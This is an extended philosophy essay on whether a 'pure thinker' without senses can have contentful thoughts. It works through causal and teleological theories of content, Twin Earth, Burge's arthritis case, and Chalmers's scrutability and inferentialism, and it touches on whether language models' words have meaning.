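Unger's duplicate of a person who has lost all her senses is a good test of this view. To fill in the case, suppose a woman kept a dog called Fido for ten years and then lost all her senses in an accident. She is now thinking that Fido was a good dog, and that 91 is not prime because it is 7 times 13. At this moment, an exact duplicate of her comes into existence somewhere else, with its brain in the same state and no working senses. The duplicate has never met a dog or counted anything.

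It is hard to believe that the duplicate is thinking about Fido, even though she has the same images and inner speech as the woman. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper started much of the current interest in causal theories of content, asked what makes a photograph of Judy a photograph of her and not of her identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks like both sisters, so resemblance can't be the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that the photograph is of Judy because she played the right part in causing it. Fido played no such part in causing the duplicate's image of a dog, which is more like a stain that happens to look like him.

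Anyone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth story can agree up to this point, but externalists disagree about whether the duplicate can think about 91. A weak externalist can say that she has no thoughts about Fido, and perhaps none about dogs, but does judge that 91 is not prime. A strong externalist has to say that she judges nothing at all. Chalmers expects defenders of sensory grounding to split over such cases, because strong externalists may deny that the duplicate thinks while others allow that she does.

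History matters in other cases too, so denying that the duplicate has thoughts is less harsh than it sounds. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one but isn't money, because the wrong people printed it. For a strong externalist, the duplicate's states are something like forged thoughts. To go beyond this comparison, the externalist needs to explain what kind of history makes a brain state a thought about dogs.

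### Causal theories

According to causal theories of content, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Suppose a group of neurons in a child's brain fires whenever she sees a dog. On the simplest causal theory, the firing means whatever sets it off. One evening she sees a fox in poor light, the same neurons fire, and she takes the fox for a dog. The simplest theory implies that she isn't mistaken. Since a fox can also set off the neurons, the firing means *dog or fox*, which is true of the animal in front of her. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and causal theorists differ mainly over which causes determine what a thought is about.

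Fred Dretske appealed to the way a child learns. During training, a teacher makes sure that only real dogs, seen in good light, set off the neurons, and so the neurons acquire the function of responding to dogs. If a fox sets them off later, that is an error. Fodor objected that a fox in poor light would have set them off during training too, so perhaps they acquired the function of responding to dogs or foxes.

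In Fodor's own theory, the neurons mean *dog* because the causal laws linking them to other things depend on the law linking them to dogs. Foxes, for example, set off the neurons only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting them off, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still set them off if foxes stopped.

On Dretske's theory, the duplicate's neurons don't mean *dog*, because she has never learned anything. Fodor's theory is less clear-cut, at least in the version that relies on laws alone, because it concerns what would set off the neurons, not what has. No dog can now set them off in either woman, since neither can see. Fodor could appeal to what would set them off if the women's senses worked, but that is the same for both, so his theory gives no reason to deny the duplicate a thought that the original woman has. A machine built without senses has a weaker case for having such a thought,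 because no law connects dogs with anything inside it.

### Teleological theories

Teleological theories start from biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. If some rabbits had neurons that fired when a dog was near and made them freeze, dogs would notice those rabbits less often. The rabbits would leave more offspring, and the neurons would become common. On a teleological theory, the firing would then mean *dog* because it had helped the rabbits' ancestors escape dogs' notice. If a paper bag set it off, the rabbit would be mistaking the bag for a dog.

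Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who both published theories of this kind in 1984, focus on how a representation benefits the creature that uses it. Karen Neander focuses on what the senses were selected to respond to. The two approaches can assign different meanings to the same state. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things and so catches flies. A benefit-based theory suggests that the frog's visual state means something like *food*, while Neander holds that it means *something small, dark and moving*, because a frog's eyes cannot detect nutrients.

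Selection can happen within a single lifetime. Papineau also counts learning, and Dretske's later theory counts conditioning. But on these theories functions always come from the past, and the duplicate has no past, so neither her neurons nor her heart has a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most defenders of these theories accept that two exact physical replicas can differ in what their thoughts refer to.

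In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact physical double of him. He denied that this "Swampman" would have any thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that other philosophers are so sure Swampman would have thoughts that they use the case as an objection to the views of Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander.

### Why someone would accept such a theory

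Causal and teleological theorists try to explain how a physical thing can be about anything. A percent sign means *percent* because people have agreed to use it that way. Thoughts can't all get their meaning from agreement, because people need thoughts in order to agree. These philosophers therefore look for facts that don't already involve meaning but can give rise to it, such as causes and selection histories.

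Anyone who says that a pure thinker's state is about the number two faces a hard question from the externalist: which facts make it so? The intentions of the machine's builders can't be the answer, because then its symbols would have meaning only as a percent sign does, through what people use it to mean.

Putnam made a similar demand in a 1981 book. He described an ant that crawls over sand and leaves a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. He argued that the ant has not drawn Churchill, and that words and mental images don't stand for things merely by resembling them either. He then imagined a universe in which every thinking creature is, and always has been, a brain in a vat. An automatic computer, which exists by chance, feeds the brains signals that give them experiences just like ours.

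When one of these brains thinks "there is a tree", it is not thinking of real trees, because no tree has ever affected its use of the word. At most it refers to trees in the simulated scene, or to whatever in the computer produces them. Its word "vat" does not refer to real vats either, so a brain that thinks "I am a brain in a vat" fails to describe its own situation. Putnam concluded that nobody who thinks they have always been such a brain can be right.

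Putnam's brains in vats at least receive signals from a computer. A pure thinker receives nothing, so it seems to have even less to think about. But Putnam's argument is about words for things such as trees and vats, and it does not show that a brain in a vat cannot add.

### Twin Earth and the number two

Chalmers accepts that having the ordinary concept of water plausibly requires a connection to water, which a pure thinker would lack. But he denies that the standard externalist arguments show that every concept requires a connection of this kind.

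A Twin Earth story needs two things that seem the same to people but have different hidden natures, as H₂O and XYZ do. The number two has no hidden nature that could differ from planet to planet. If people on Twin Earth count, add and multiply with a word exactly as we do with "two", it is hard to see what else the word could refer to. Likewise, if people use a word to join two statements, and treat the result as true exactly when both statements are true, the word means *and* on any planet.

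Chalmers also finds it hard to construct a Twin Earth case for metaphysical concepts such as *object*, semantic concepts such as *truth*, and causal concepts. Causation is the least secure of these examples, and it faces a problem that arithmetic and logic don't. Some philosophers believe we have learned from physics that causation is the transfer of energy or some similar quantity. If so, there might be a Twin Earth where something else links the events that people call causes and effects, and "cause" would refer to different things on the two planets, as "water" does. Chalmers could answer that this would be another way of causing things, just as he says that Martians could have another way of thinking, but someone who accepts the physical account of causation need not agree.

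### Burge's arthritis case

Tyler Burge's argument for externalism applies more widely, because it does not depend on hidden natures. In 1979 he described a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The man comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh and tells his doctor, who replies that this is impossible because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. As a review of *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells it, the man gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

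Burge then imagines the same man in a community where people also use "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. There he is using the word correctly, and Burge holds that he has no thoughts about arthritis. As McKinsey describes the case, his beliefs seem to be about a general class of rheumatoid ailments. The man's body, history and inner life are the same in both situations until the doctor corrects him, so Burge concludes that the content of his thoughts depends partly on how other people use words.

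Burge calls the last step of his argument "an interpretation of the counterfactual case", as quoted in MIT course notes. McKinsey questions whether the case shows as much as philosophers commonly claim. One could say instead that the man has his own concept of arthritis in both communities, and that this concept covers the thigh. Chalmers doesn't need this alternative, because he finds Burge's argument plausible.

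One can construct a similar case even for arithmetic. Suppose a man believes that 1 is a prime number. A mathematician tells him that primes are by definition greater than 1, and he accepts the correction. If he had instead lived in a community whose mathematicians count 1 as prime, as some did in the past, his belief would have been true. If Burge is right, the man has a different concept in each community. Chalmers accepts that any concept, even *two*, *can* depend on a thinker's surroundings in this way.

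This happens because the man defers to mathematicians. He means by "prime" whatever they mean, so he drops his own belief when they correct him. A pure thinker has nobody to defer to. If it applies a symbol to exactly those numbers that have two divisors, no community can make the symbol mean anything else. A language model's words, however, come from people who have had contact with things, which is why some externalists hold that it can refer. Burge has described one way a concept can get its content, and Chalmers sees no reason in this to think that it is the only way. Burge's own thesis, anti-individualism, is also weaker than strong externalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* defines it as the claim that *most* representational mental states depend for their natures on factors beyond the individual.

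### Theories that overrule intuitions

Chalmers has a good reply to anyone who became an externalist because of Twin Earth or the arthritis case. He points out that neither case undermines the intuition that a being without senses, who defers to nobody, might think that two plus two is four.

Millikan and Neander, however, do not base their theories mainly on intuitions about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says teleological theories are usually "real nature" theories. On this view, people can recognise thoughts in one another without knowing what makes them thoughts, just as they can recognise water without knowing its fundamental nature. If selection history turns out to be the real nature of content, intuitions about duplicates and sealed machines count for little. Selection history is therefore a serious candidate for the hidden essence that Chalmers says nobody has found.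 His fallback about "schminking" doesn't answer defenders of these theories, who, like Harnad, deny that such a being's states have content.

The internalists Terry Horgan and John Tienson tried to refute such theories directly in 2002, using the belief that there are more than ten Mersenne primes (primes, such as 7 and 31, that are one less than a power of two). They argued that there is something it is like to have this belief, that two people whose experiences were exactly alike would share some content whatever their surroundings, and that what experience is like depends only on what is inside a person. If so, some content also depends only on what is inside a person, and strong externalism is false. But Dretske and Michael Tye hold that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and that what it represents depends on the person's surroundings. Someone who agrees with them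 will reject Horgan and Tienson's last premise.

It may be more effective to ask how well supported the theories are. People accept that XYZ would not be water because the chemistry of water is so well established. No theory of content is as well established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix content from those that don't, and that their attempts repeatedly risk assuming the meaning they are supposed to explain. In Dretske's story, for instance, if we say that the child's neurons mean *dog* because the teacher intended her to learn about dogs, we explain the content of one thought by the content of another.

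Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, says that work on such theories flourished in the 1980s and stalled in the mid-1990s because no plausible theory covered all thoughts. He thinks causal and teleological theories are promising for perception but seem "hopeless" for complex concepts such as democracy, mathematics and education. He was arguing for his own rival theory, so he was not neutral, but causal theorists have conceded much of his point about mathematics.

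### Numbers, "not" and tomorrow

Numbers don't cause anything, so no neurons fire because of the number two in the way that they fire because of a dog. Addition and negation raise the same problem for causal theories of meaning. Causal theorists typically respond by giving only a sufficient condition. Stampe, Dretske and Fodor say that a state means *dog* *if* dogs cause it in the right way, not *only if* they do. A state that isn't caused in this way may still have content, and in logic and mathematics that content may come from the state's role in reasoning.

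This concession matters for pure thinkers because a theory that gives only a sufficient condition for content cannot show that anything lacks content. If a person's symbol for addition gets its meaning from something other than causal contact with addition, a pure thinker's symbol might get its meaning the same way. A causal theorist who wanted to deny that Unger's duplicate judges that 91 is not prime would have to make causal contact necessary for all content, and then explain how anyone thinks about 91.

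Thoughts that refer to themselves raise a similar problem for causal theories, as Buras argued in 2009. The thought "this thought is taking place in my brain" is about itself, but nothing causes itself. A causal theory doesn't have to require a cause outside the thinker, though. If one part of a pure thinker reliably registers what another part is doing, a causal theorist could say that the first part represents the activity of the second.

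Teleological theorists have more options. Millikan points out that tomorrow never causes a thought about tomorrow. Her theory requires only that the thought has been useful in the past for reasons that involve what it represents. Thoughts about small numbers might meet this requirement. A monkey that sees two leopards go behind a rock and only one come out might stay in its tree. If monkeys like this outlived those that lost count, one of their brain states might have come to represent *two*.

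It is much harder to see how natural selection could explain thoughts about Euclid's theorem. None of our ancestors left more offspring because there are infinitely many primes. A theorist could say that these thoughts consist of simpler concepts that do have an evolutionary history, but then has to explain how simple concepts combine into complex ones, which philosophers have found very difficult. Mathematics also involves distinctions that seem too fine for selection to explain. In Fodor's example, a closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles. Selection for responding to one property would seem to be selection for responding to the other, but a student can have a concept of each without knowing that they always go together. One reply is that the two concepts have different parts, *side* and *angle*, but this again requires an account of how concepts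 combine. Neander avoids these difficulties by limiting her theory to perception, but then it has no implications for whether a pure thinker can do arithmetic.

Suppose someone develops a teleological theory that covers all of mathematics. Unger's duplicate would then have no thoughts, but pure thinkers could still be possible, because a thinker can have a history without having senses. Imagine many sealed programs without inputs, and a blind mechanism that deletes those whose internal states fail to match correct sums and copies the rest with small changes. The mechanism has to be blind because if engineers deliberately chose the programs, a critic could say that the content came from the engineers. After many rounds, the surviving programs have the states they do because those states match sums, which is roughly what a teleological theory requires. None of the programs has sensed anything,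 and none needed to, just as no rabbit had to notice the selection that gave rabbits' neurons their functions. So even a strong teleological theory may require only a history, not the senses that the sense-thought thesis requires.

The externalist could also accept that *two* and *not* get their content from their role in reasoning, but claim that reasoning has content only in a thinker that also has some contact with the world. Chalmers gives her a reason to say this. He notes that reasoning relates one mental state to another, whereas truth relates a mental state to the world, so an account of content based on reasoning needs something to connect the two. He also warns that if reasoning alone determines content, one can often swap the things that thoughts are about without changing the reasoning. His solution is a small group of basic concepts that get their content in some other way, largely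 from experience. In the address, however, he concedes that a pure thinker would lack most of these concepts, except perhaps those of consciousness and related mental states. He therefore has to explain how such a thinker's reasoning could be about anything when so little connects it to the world.

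## A thinker that knows the world only by its structure

Catherine Wilson, a historian of philosophy, thinks Descartes should have been more candid about what it would be like to outlive one's body. In her version of what he should have written, souls without bodies see, hear and feel nothing, and are capable at most of imageless thought and intellectual memory, which she calls "almost nothing". Chalmers agrees that being a pure thinker would not be much fun, but he holds that such a thinker could think about far more than arithmetic, including a world it has never perceived.

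### What a pure thinker could think about the world

A pure thinker could have Descartes's thought *I think, therefore I am*. The thought requires the concepts *I*, *think*, *exist* and *therefore*, and Chalmers sees no good argument that any of them depends on the senses or on contact with the environment. A pure thinker could also have metaphysical, causal and semantic concepts such as *object*, *property*, *part*, *cause*, *law* and *truth*, for which, in his view, Twin Earth cases don't work.

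With these concepts a pure thinker could think about things other than itself. It could wonder whether any other thinkers exist, or judge that something causes its thoughts. It could even form scientific hypotheses, such as that there are three quantities, one of which by law always equals the other two multiplied together. This is true of force, mass and acceleration, and also of the voltage, current and resistance of an ordinary wire. The thinker wouldn't know what it is like to push something, or what a wire looks like, but its hypothesis would be true.

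Chalmers calls such concepts structural and concludes that pure thinkers would be largely "structuralist" thinkers about everything outside the mind. He compares their hypotheses to physics as structural realists understand it. On that view, we learn from science how things are related, but not what they are like in themselves.

### What it would lack

Someone who sees a cup on a table can think *that is chipped* without being able to give a description that fits only that cup. A pure thinker perceives nothing, so it can't single out objects in this way. It has to rely on descriptions, such as *the thing that is causing this thought*.

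Names raise a similar problem. Chalmers thinks that having the concept *Barack Obama* arguably requires a causal and cognitive connection to Obama. A pure thinker could at best think of him as the person with certain characteristics, which is not quite the same. Saul Kripke's example of Kurt Gödel, which Chalmers (2012) discusses in *Constructing the World*, illustrates the difference. Many people know only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If he turned out to have stolen the proof, they would still have been thinking about Gödel, but they would have been wrong about him. A pure thinker with only the description *the person who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic* would have been thinking about the proof's real author.

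A pure thinker would also lack a full grasp of bodily actions such as walking and dancing, and would not know how to ride a bicycle. It could have concepts of mental actions, such as judging and deciding. Its concept of a colour like red would be incomplete at best.

Chalmers finds space harder to decide. He thinks part of our concept of space comes from how space appears to us in perception, and a pure thinker would lack that part. But it could still have a mathematical concept of space. It could know, for instance, that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly, while having no sense of what it is for something to be nearby. Time may be easier, because a thinker aware of its own thoughts could notice them coming one after another.

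### What introspection would add

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could arguably have the thought *I think* without introspection, but would need introspection to know that the thought was true.

A pure thinker with introspection could also look for explanations of its own thoughts. Suppose the number seven keeps coming to mind whenever it works on a long proof, though nothing in its reasoning leads there. It might infer that something outside its awareness causes this, and test the idea by starting another long proof. Chalmers suggests that a pure thinker could develop "a small empirical science" of its own patterns of thought. It could also pick out particular thoughts as *this one* or *that one*, which would give it a few concrete things to refer to without describing them.

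Without introspection, a pure thinker could reason only a priori, without relying on experience. It could still speculate that something causes its thoughts, but it would have little reason to believe this. A critic who counts introspection as an inner sense can therefore deny that a pure thinker could know much about the world, but she would need a separate argument to show that it could not think about the world at all.

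### Scrutability

Chalmers's account of how such thoughts get their content starts from an idea of Pierre-Simon Laplace's. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one moment, and could work out everything else from that. Chalmers keeps the idea that a limited stock of truths could settle all the others, but he gives the intellect more truths to start with, because the laws of physics may not determine the future and complete knowledge of particles may not tell anyone what it is like to see red. He also has the intellect work out what follows if those truths hold, so that it can reason about our world without living in it and doesn't have to predict its own actions.

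The result is the scrutability thesis. For every truth S, there is some description D in a small basic vocabulary such that an ideal reasoner could know a priori that *if D, then S*.

Chalmers's favourite illustration comes from Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 attacked the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In Gettier's example, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones has sold his car, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet most philosophers agree it isn't knowledge.

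People who hear this story can work out that Smith lacks knowledge from just the description, which never uses the word "know", and their grasp of the concept. They can do so even though philosophers have tried definitions of knowledge with as many as fourteen clauses and never found one that escapes all counterexamples. Scrutability therefore doesn't require that anyone can define the concept.

Chalmers most often uses a description called PQTI. In *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, P stands for all the truths of microphysics, and Q for all the truths about what conscious experiences are like. T adds "that's all", which is needed because a list of what exists doesn't rule out ghosts unless we add that the list is complete. The I covers who and where the speaker is, and what time it is.

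PQTI is probably not the smallest possible base, because concepts such as *charge* may be analysable in terms of laws and observable effects. In his lecture on inferentialism, Chalmers lists nine groups of candidates for the truly basic concepts. He thinks some get their content from acquaintance, a direct awareness of what they refer to, and he classes others as structural. The table combines his list with his remarks on pure thinkers in the address.

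| Group | Examples | Kind | Could a pure thinker have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | *not*, *there exists* | structural | yes |
| Mathematical | *set*, *number*, *successor* | structural | yes |
| Laws of nature | *law* | structural | yes |
| Fundamentality | *in virtue of* | structural | yes |
| Normative | *ought*, *good* | perhaps structural | open |
| Experience | *conscious* | acquaintance | perhaps |
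| Space and time | *space*, *time* | perhaps acquaintance | the mathematical structure of space, and perhaps time |
| Secondary qualities | *colour* | acquaintance | not fully |
| Indexical | *I*, *now*, *this* | acquaintance | *I*, and with introspection *this* for its own thoughts |

The scrutability thesis is controversial. Followers of W. V. Quine doubt that what people can know a priori really differs from what they learn from experience, so they will reject the account at this point. Chalmers defends the distinction in the book and assumes it in the lecture.

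### Primary intensions

If a full enough description of our world settles what our concepts apply to, then descriptions of other ways the world might turn out should settle what the concepts would apply to there. Chalmers calls these ways *scenarios*. The primary intension of a concept is a function that maps each scenario to what the concept picks out there. The primary intension of *water* yields H₂O in a scenario like Earth and XYZ in a scenario like Putnam's Twin Earth. The primary intension of a whole thought yields "true" or "false" in each scenario, so it gives the conditions under which the thought is true.

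Under some plausible assumptions, primary intensions depend only on what is inside a thinker. Putnam's two Oscars then have the same primary intension for *water*, but they refer to different liquids because they live in different scenarios. Internalists need this kind of content, and it doesn't obviously require senses.

Suppose, for example, that a pure thinker has a concept, SOURCE, for whatever began the chain of causes that led to its thoughts. The three scenarios below are described in terms that Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could understand, and in each one, nothing exists beyond what is described.

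| Scenario | What SOURCE picks out | What *nearest cause* picks out |
|---|---|---|
| A thing with three parts causes my thoughts, and nothing causes that thing. | the thing with three parts | the thing with three parts |
| A thing with five parts causes a thing with three parts, which causes my thoughts. Nothing causes the thing with five parts. | the thing with five parts | the thing with three parts |
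| Nothing causes my thoughts. | nothing | nothing |

The middle column gives the primary intension of SOURCE for these scenarios, and the last column gives that of a different concept, *the nearest cause of my thoughts*. Something must make the thinker's symbol express the first concept rather than the second.

### How inferences determine an intension

Chalmers thinks the thinker's own inferences can do this. We collect the a priori inferences the thinker is disposed to make with the concept, then look for an intension on which none of them leads from true premises to a false conclusion in any scenario.

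Suppose the thinker is disposed to infer that something is the SOURCE if it leads to the thinker's thoughts and has no cause of its own. Suppose it is also disposed to infer that whatever is the SOURCE has both features. If SOURCE meant *nearest cause*, the second inference would fail in the scenario with two things, because the thing with three parts has a cause. The first inference also rules out an intension on which SOURCE never picks out anything. But if the thinker were disposed to infer only that the SOURCE leads to its thoughts, both columns of the table would pass the test. Chalmers would then say that the concept's intension is indeterminate.

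Few ordinary concepts come with such tidy inferences. A person will normally infer that a justified true belief is knowledge, but will withdraw that conclusion on learning that the belief rests on a falsehood. To allow for such inferences, Chalmers proposes choosing an intension that makes them hold in as many scenarios as possible, with the correcting inference taking priority over the one it corrects.

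Some sets of inferences determine no content. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", which lets one infer *A tonk B* from *A*, and *B* from *A tonk B*. With "tonk", anyone who believes that snow is white can conclude that pigs fly. No intension makes both inferences safe unless everything follows from everything, and Chalmers concludes that nobody could have such a concept.

### Swapping the things a thinker thinks about

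This method gives SOURCE a content only because *cause*, *part* and *my thoughts* already have content. This is why Chalmers's theory has two tiers. The first consists of basic concepts, and all other concepts get their content from these through inference. But he describes the first tier, which is largely experiential, as "mostly absent" in a pure thinker.

For example, a thinker might have three names, *a*, *b* and *c*, one predicate, *F*, and one relation, *R*. The table gives two interpretations of these symbols.

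| Symbol | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | the Sun | the Earth |
| *b* | the Earth | the Moon |
| *c* | the Moon | the Sun |
| *F* | is a star | has oceans |
| *R* | is larger than | has an English name that comes earlier in the alphabet than |

On the first interpretation, the sentence *a is F* means that the Sun is a star, and on the second it means that the Earth has oceans. Both are true. The sentence *b is F* means that the Earth is a star or that the Moon has oceans, both false. The sentence *a is R to b* means that the Sun is larger than the Earth or that "Earth" comes before "Moon" in the alphabet, both true. Every other sentence built from these symbols with words such as *not*, *and* and *every* also has the same truth value on both interpretations.

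The inferences match too. If *a* is *R* to *b* and *b* is *R* to *c*, then *a* is *R* to *c*, whether *R* compares sizes or alphabetical positions. So we can't tell from the truth of the thinker's beliefs or the quality of its reasoning whether *a* refers to the Sun or the Earth.

The second interpretation in this example uses familiar properties, but it doesn't have to. We can reshuffle any set of objects and let each predicate apply to an object's replacement exactly when it applied to the original. We can do this in every scenario, so the problem remains even if we require the inferences to be safe in all of them. Philosophers call this the permutation problem.

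People avoid the problem if perception already ties some of their concepts to the world. If *R* definitely means *is larger than*, and the thinker's beliefs are true, then *a* must be the Sun, because nothing else on the list is larger than both of the others. Chalmers argues in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Robbie Williams, that spatial concepts might be enough. Someone who gets the concept *one metre apart* from perception can think about things 200 metres away that she has never seen. But a pure thinker has no full concept of space, so it can't use *larger than* or *one metre apart* in this way.

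### Newman's objection

A pure thinker might try to do without names and fixed predicates. Instead of claiming that *a* is *F*, it could claim only that some things have *some* property and stand in *some* relation, forming a certain pattern. Then it wouldn't matter which property *F* stood for. But in 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that claims like this are almost empty.

Suppose the thinker believes that there are exactly three things, and that one of them has some property and bears some relation to the other two, while one of those two bears the same relation to the other. The Sun, the Earth and the Moon fit this pattern, but so do any three coins. One can choose a coin, take *being that coin* as the property, and list the pairs of coins that the relation should hold between. If every collection of things counts as a property and every list of pairs counts as a relation,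 any three things fit the pattern, so the thinker has claimed only that there are exactly three things.

Newman was criticising Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science describes the structure of the physical world. Rudolf Carnap ran into the same problem independently in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt*, also published in 1928, in which he tried to derive all truths from a single sentence about which experiences resemble one another. Chalmers gives the sentence for a world that contains only two experiences, each of which is similar to itself but not to the other. After Carnap replaces *similar* with *some relation R*, the sentence becomes:

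∃R ∃x ∃y (Rxx ∧ Ryy ∧ ¬Rxy ∧ ¬Ryx ∧ ∀w (w = x ∨ w = y))

In words, there are exactly two things, and there is a relation that each bears to itself but not to the other. The relation *is the same thing as* fits this description in any world with exactly two things, whether or not they are experiences.

Both men responded by adding something to pure structure, as Chalmers explains in *From the Aufbau to the Canberra Plan*. Russell conceded Newman's point and said that people also grasp one relation, the overlap in space and time between what they sense and physical objects. Carnap restricted his claim to relations that people can experience. He said this restriction was a matter of logic, but few philosophers have agreed. Neither answer helps a pure thinker much, because it has no sensations to compare with objects, and the only relations it could experience are between its own thoughts.

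### Causes and laws

Chalmers answers that a pure thinker has the concepts *cause*, *law* and *in virtue of*, as well as the logical concepts that Newman's objection allows. The hypothesis that *by law* one quantity is the product of two others isn't trivially true, because listing pairs of coins doesn't create a law that connects them, and a world could contain any number of things without such a law.

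In *From the Aufbau to the Canberra Plan*, Chalmers suggests that laws and conscious experience together might be enough to describe the world. Such a description would mention unknown properties that laws connect to one another and to experiences. An introspective pure thinker may have both ingredients, since it is aware of its own thoughts. If its concept *cause* really means *cause*, then *something causes this thought* makes a definite claim about the world beyond its mind.

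This answers Newman, but the permutation problem now arises for the structural concepts themselves. Suppose the thinker's symbol for *law* is *L*. A critic can reshuffle the objects as before and reinterpret *L* to apply to whichever patterns the new interpretation requires, without changing any of the thinker's inferences with *L*. We can't reply that these patterns aren't really laws, because the critic is asking why *L* means *law* and not something else. People may learn what a cause is partly by pushing things and feeling them push back, which a pure thinker can't do.

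### Plus and quus

The structural concepts of arithmetic face a similar challenge. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Kripke imagined a function called *quus*, which gives the same result as *plus* when both numbers are less than 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has never added a number above 56, everything she has done fits both functions. Kripke argued that her dispositions don't settle whether she means *plus* or *quus*, because they cover only finitely many cases and include dispositions to make mistakes.

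Chalmers replies that *plus* can be defined from *successor*, the concept of the next number. Adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the successor of *y* to *x* gives the successor of *x* plus *y*. So 68 plus 57 is the successor of 68 plus 56. *Quus* breaks this rule, because 68 quus 56 and 68 quus 57 are both 5, and 5 is not its own successor. Anyone who accepts the rule, and whose concept *successor* has a definite content, must mean *plus*.

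But something then has to fix the meaning of *successor*. Perhaps the thinker means a function that gives the next number up to 123, but gives 5 for 124. The thinker might rule this out by accepting that different numbers always have different successors, since this function gives 5 for both 4 and 124. Kripke's sceptic can then ask what makes *always* cover numbers the thinker has never considered. Chalmers puts *successor* in the first tier for this reason. His reply works for people who already have the concept, but we still need an account of how a pure thinker could have it too.

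### Which inferences count

According to Chalmers, the most serious objection to his theory is about how to pick out the inferences that determine a concept's content. Someone who learns that a man is a bachelor may infer that he is unmarried and also that he is untidy, but only the first inference should help determine the content of *bachelor*. The theory can't easily explain this by saying that only the first inference is a priori, because whether an inference is a priori seems to depend on the content of the thoughts it connects, and the theory is supposed to explain that content in terms of inferences.

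Chalmers wants a psychological way to identify these inferences that doesn't mention what they are about. He considers three possibilities: inferences that a person finds compelling without relying on any other belief (a proposal he adapts from Christopher Peacocke), inferences that she would never give up, and inferences that feel a certain way to her. None of these is perfect. For example, a prejudiced person could find the inference from *bachelor* to *untidy* immediately compelling and never abandon it. Chalmers calls the search for a better criterion an open research programme, and says he is "far from entirely confident" that it will succeed.

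The case of a pure thinker may be a little easier. Its inferences never rely on perception, so fewer of them need to be excluded, although it could still have bad habits of reasoning. Chalmers also aims only for a *sufficient* condition for a concept to have a certain content, and some possible pure thinker might meet that condition even if very few people did.

### What grounds structural concepts

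In the address, Chalmers puts structural concepts in the second tier and says their content derives largely from their role in a thinker's psychology. In the lecture, he had counted them among the basic concepts. If they are basic, a pure thinker keeps a good part of the first tier, but we still need to explain where these concepts get their content. The last section of the lecture offers two possible explanations.

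One option is that people are acquainted with causation in experience, or have a purely intellectual acquaintance with causes, laws and logic. An introspective pure thinker might get the concept *cause* from experiencing one of its thoughts bring about another. But Hume denied that anyone experiences one thing making another happen, even in their own mind. Intellectual acquaintance wouldn't require such an experience, but a causal theorist would want to know how a thinker can be acquainted with a law it has never encountered. Chalmers says he takes the view seriously, though he doesn't explain this in the lecture.

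The other option is that structural concepts get their content from inferential roles that don't depend on any particular set of other concepts. Chalmers leans towards this view in *Two-Dimensionalism and Inferentialism*, speculating that such roles ground structural concepts and that acquaintance grounds the other basic ones.

This works well for *and*. People infer *A and B* from *A* together with *B*, and they infer each part from *A and B*. If these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, then *A and B* must be true when both parts are true, and false otherwise. Swapping the Sun for the Earth doesn't change this.

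*Law* is harder to explain by the inferences it allows. One can infer *p* from *it is a law that p*, but this inference would be just as valid if *it is a law that* meant *it is true that*. One could add that laws allow conclusions about what would have happened in other circumstances, but then the content of *would* must be explained too. Chalmers admits that the standard problems for inferentialism arise again here, and suggests only that the methods he uses for second-tier concepts might help.

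A pure thinker might therefore have definite thoughts about logic, and perhaps about numbers, while nothing determined what its scientific hypotheses were about. The sense-thought thesis would still be false, because thinking about logic is thinking. But the pure thinker could know the world by its structure, as Chalmers hopes, only if something besides inference gave *cause* or *law* its meaning.

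### Meaning without reference

The permutation problem arises for theories in which inferences determine what thoughts refer to. Some inferentialists avoid it by dropping this claim. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill of DeepMind take roughly this approach to language models. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill 2022) argues that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts.

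Piantadosi and Hill use the example of a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass or sell stamps that exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all of these possible stamps, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things the word refers to can't determine the concept. What matters is that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Other expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine", are meaningful even though nothing could ever fit them.

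Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role, one that matters for some concepts and not for others. Their proposal is still a standard reply to sceptics about language models. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* lists it first among three such replies, and adds *prime number* and *quark* as examples of concepts that people don't ground directly in perception.

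Chalmers wants more than this. In a note to the address, he says that the content he attributes to pure thinkers is "fully truth-conditional", meaning that it determines what the world would have to be like for their thoughts to be true. In the example of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, the symbol *a* has the same conceptual role on both interpretations, so Piantadosi and Hill can say that it has much the same meaning on both. But Chalmers has to say which object the thinker has in mind, or admit that there is no answer.

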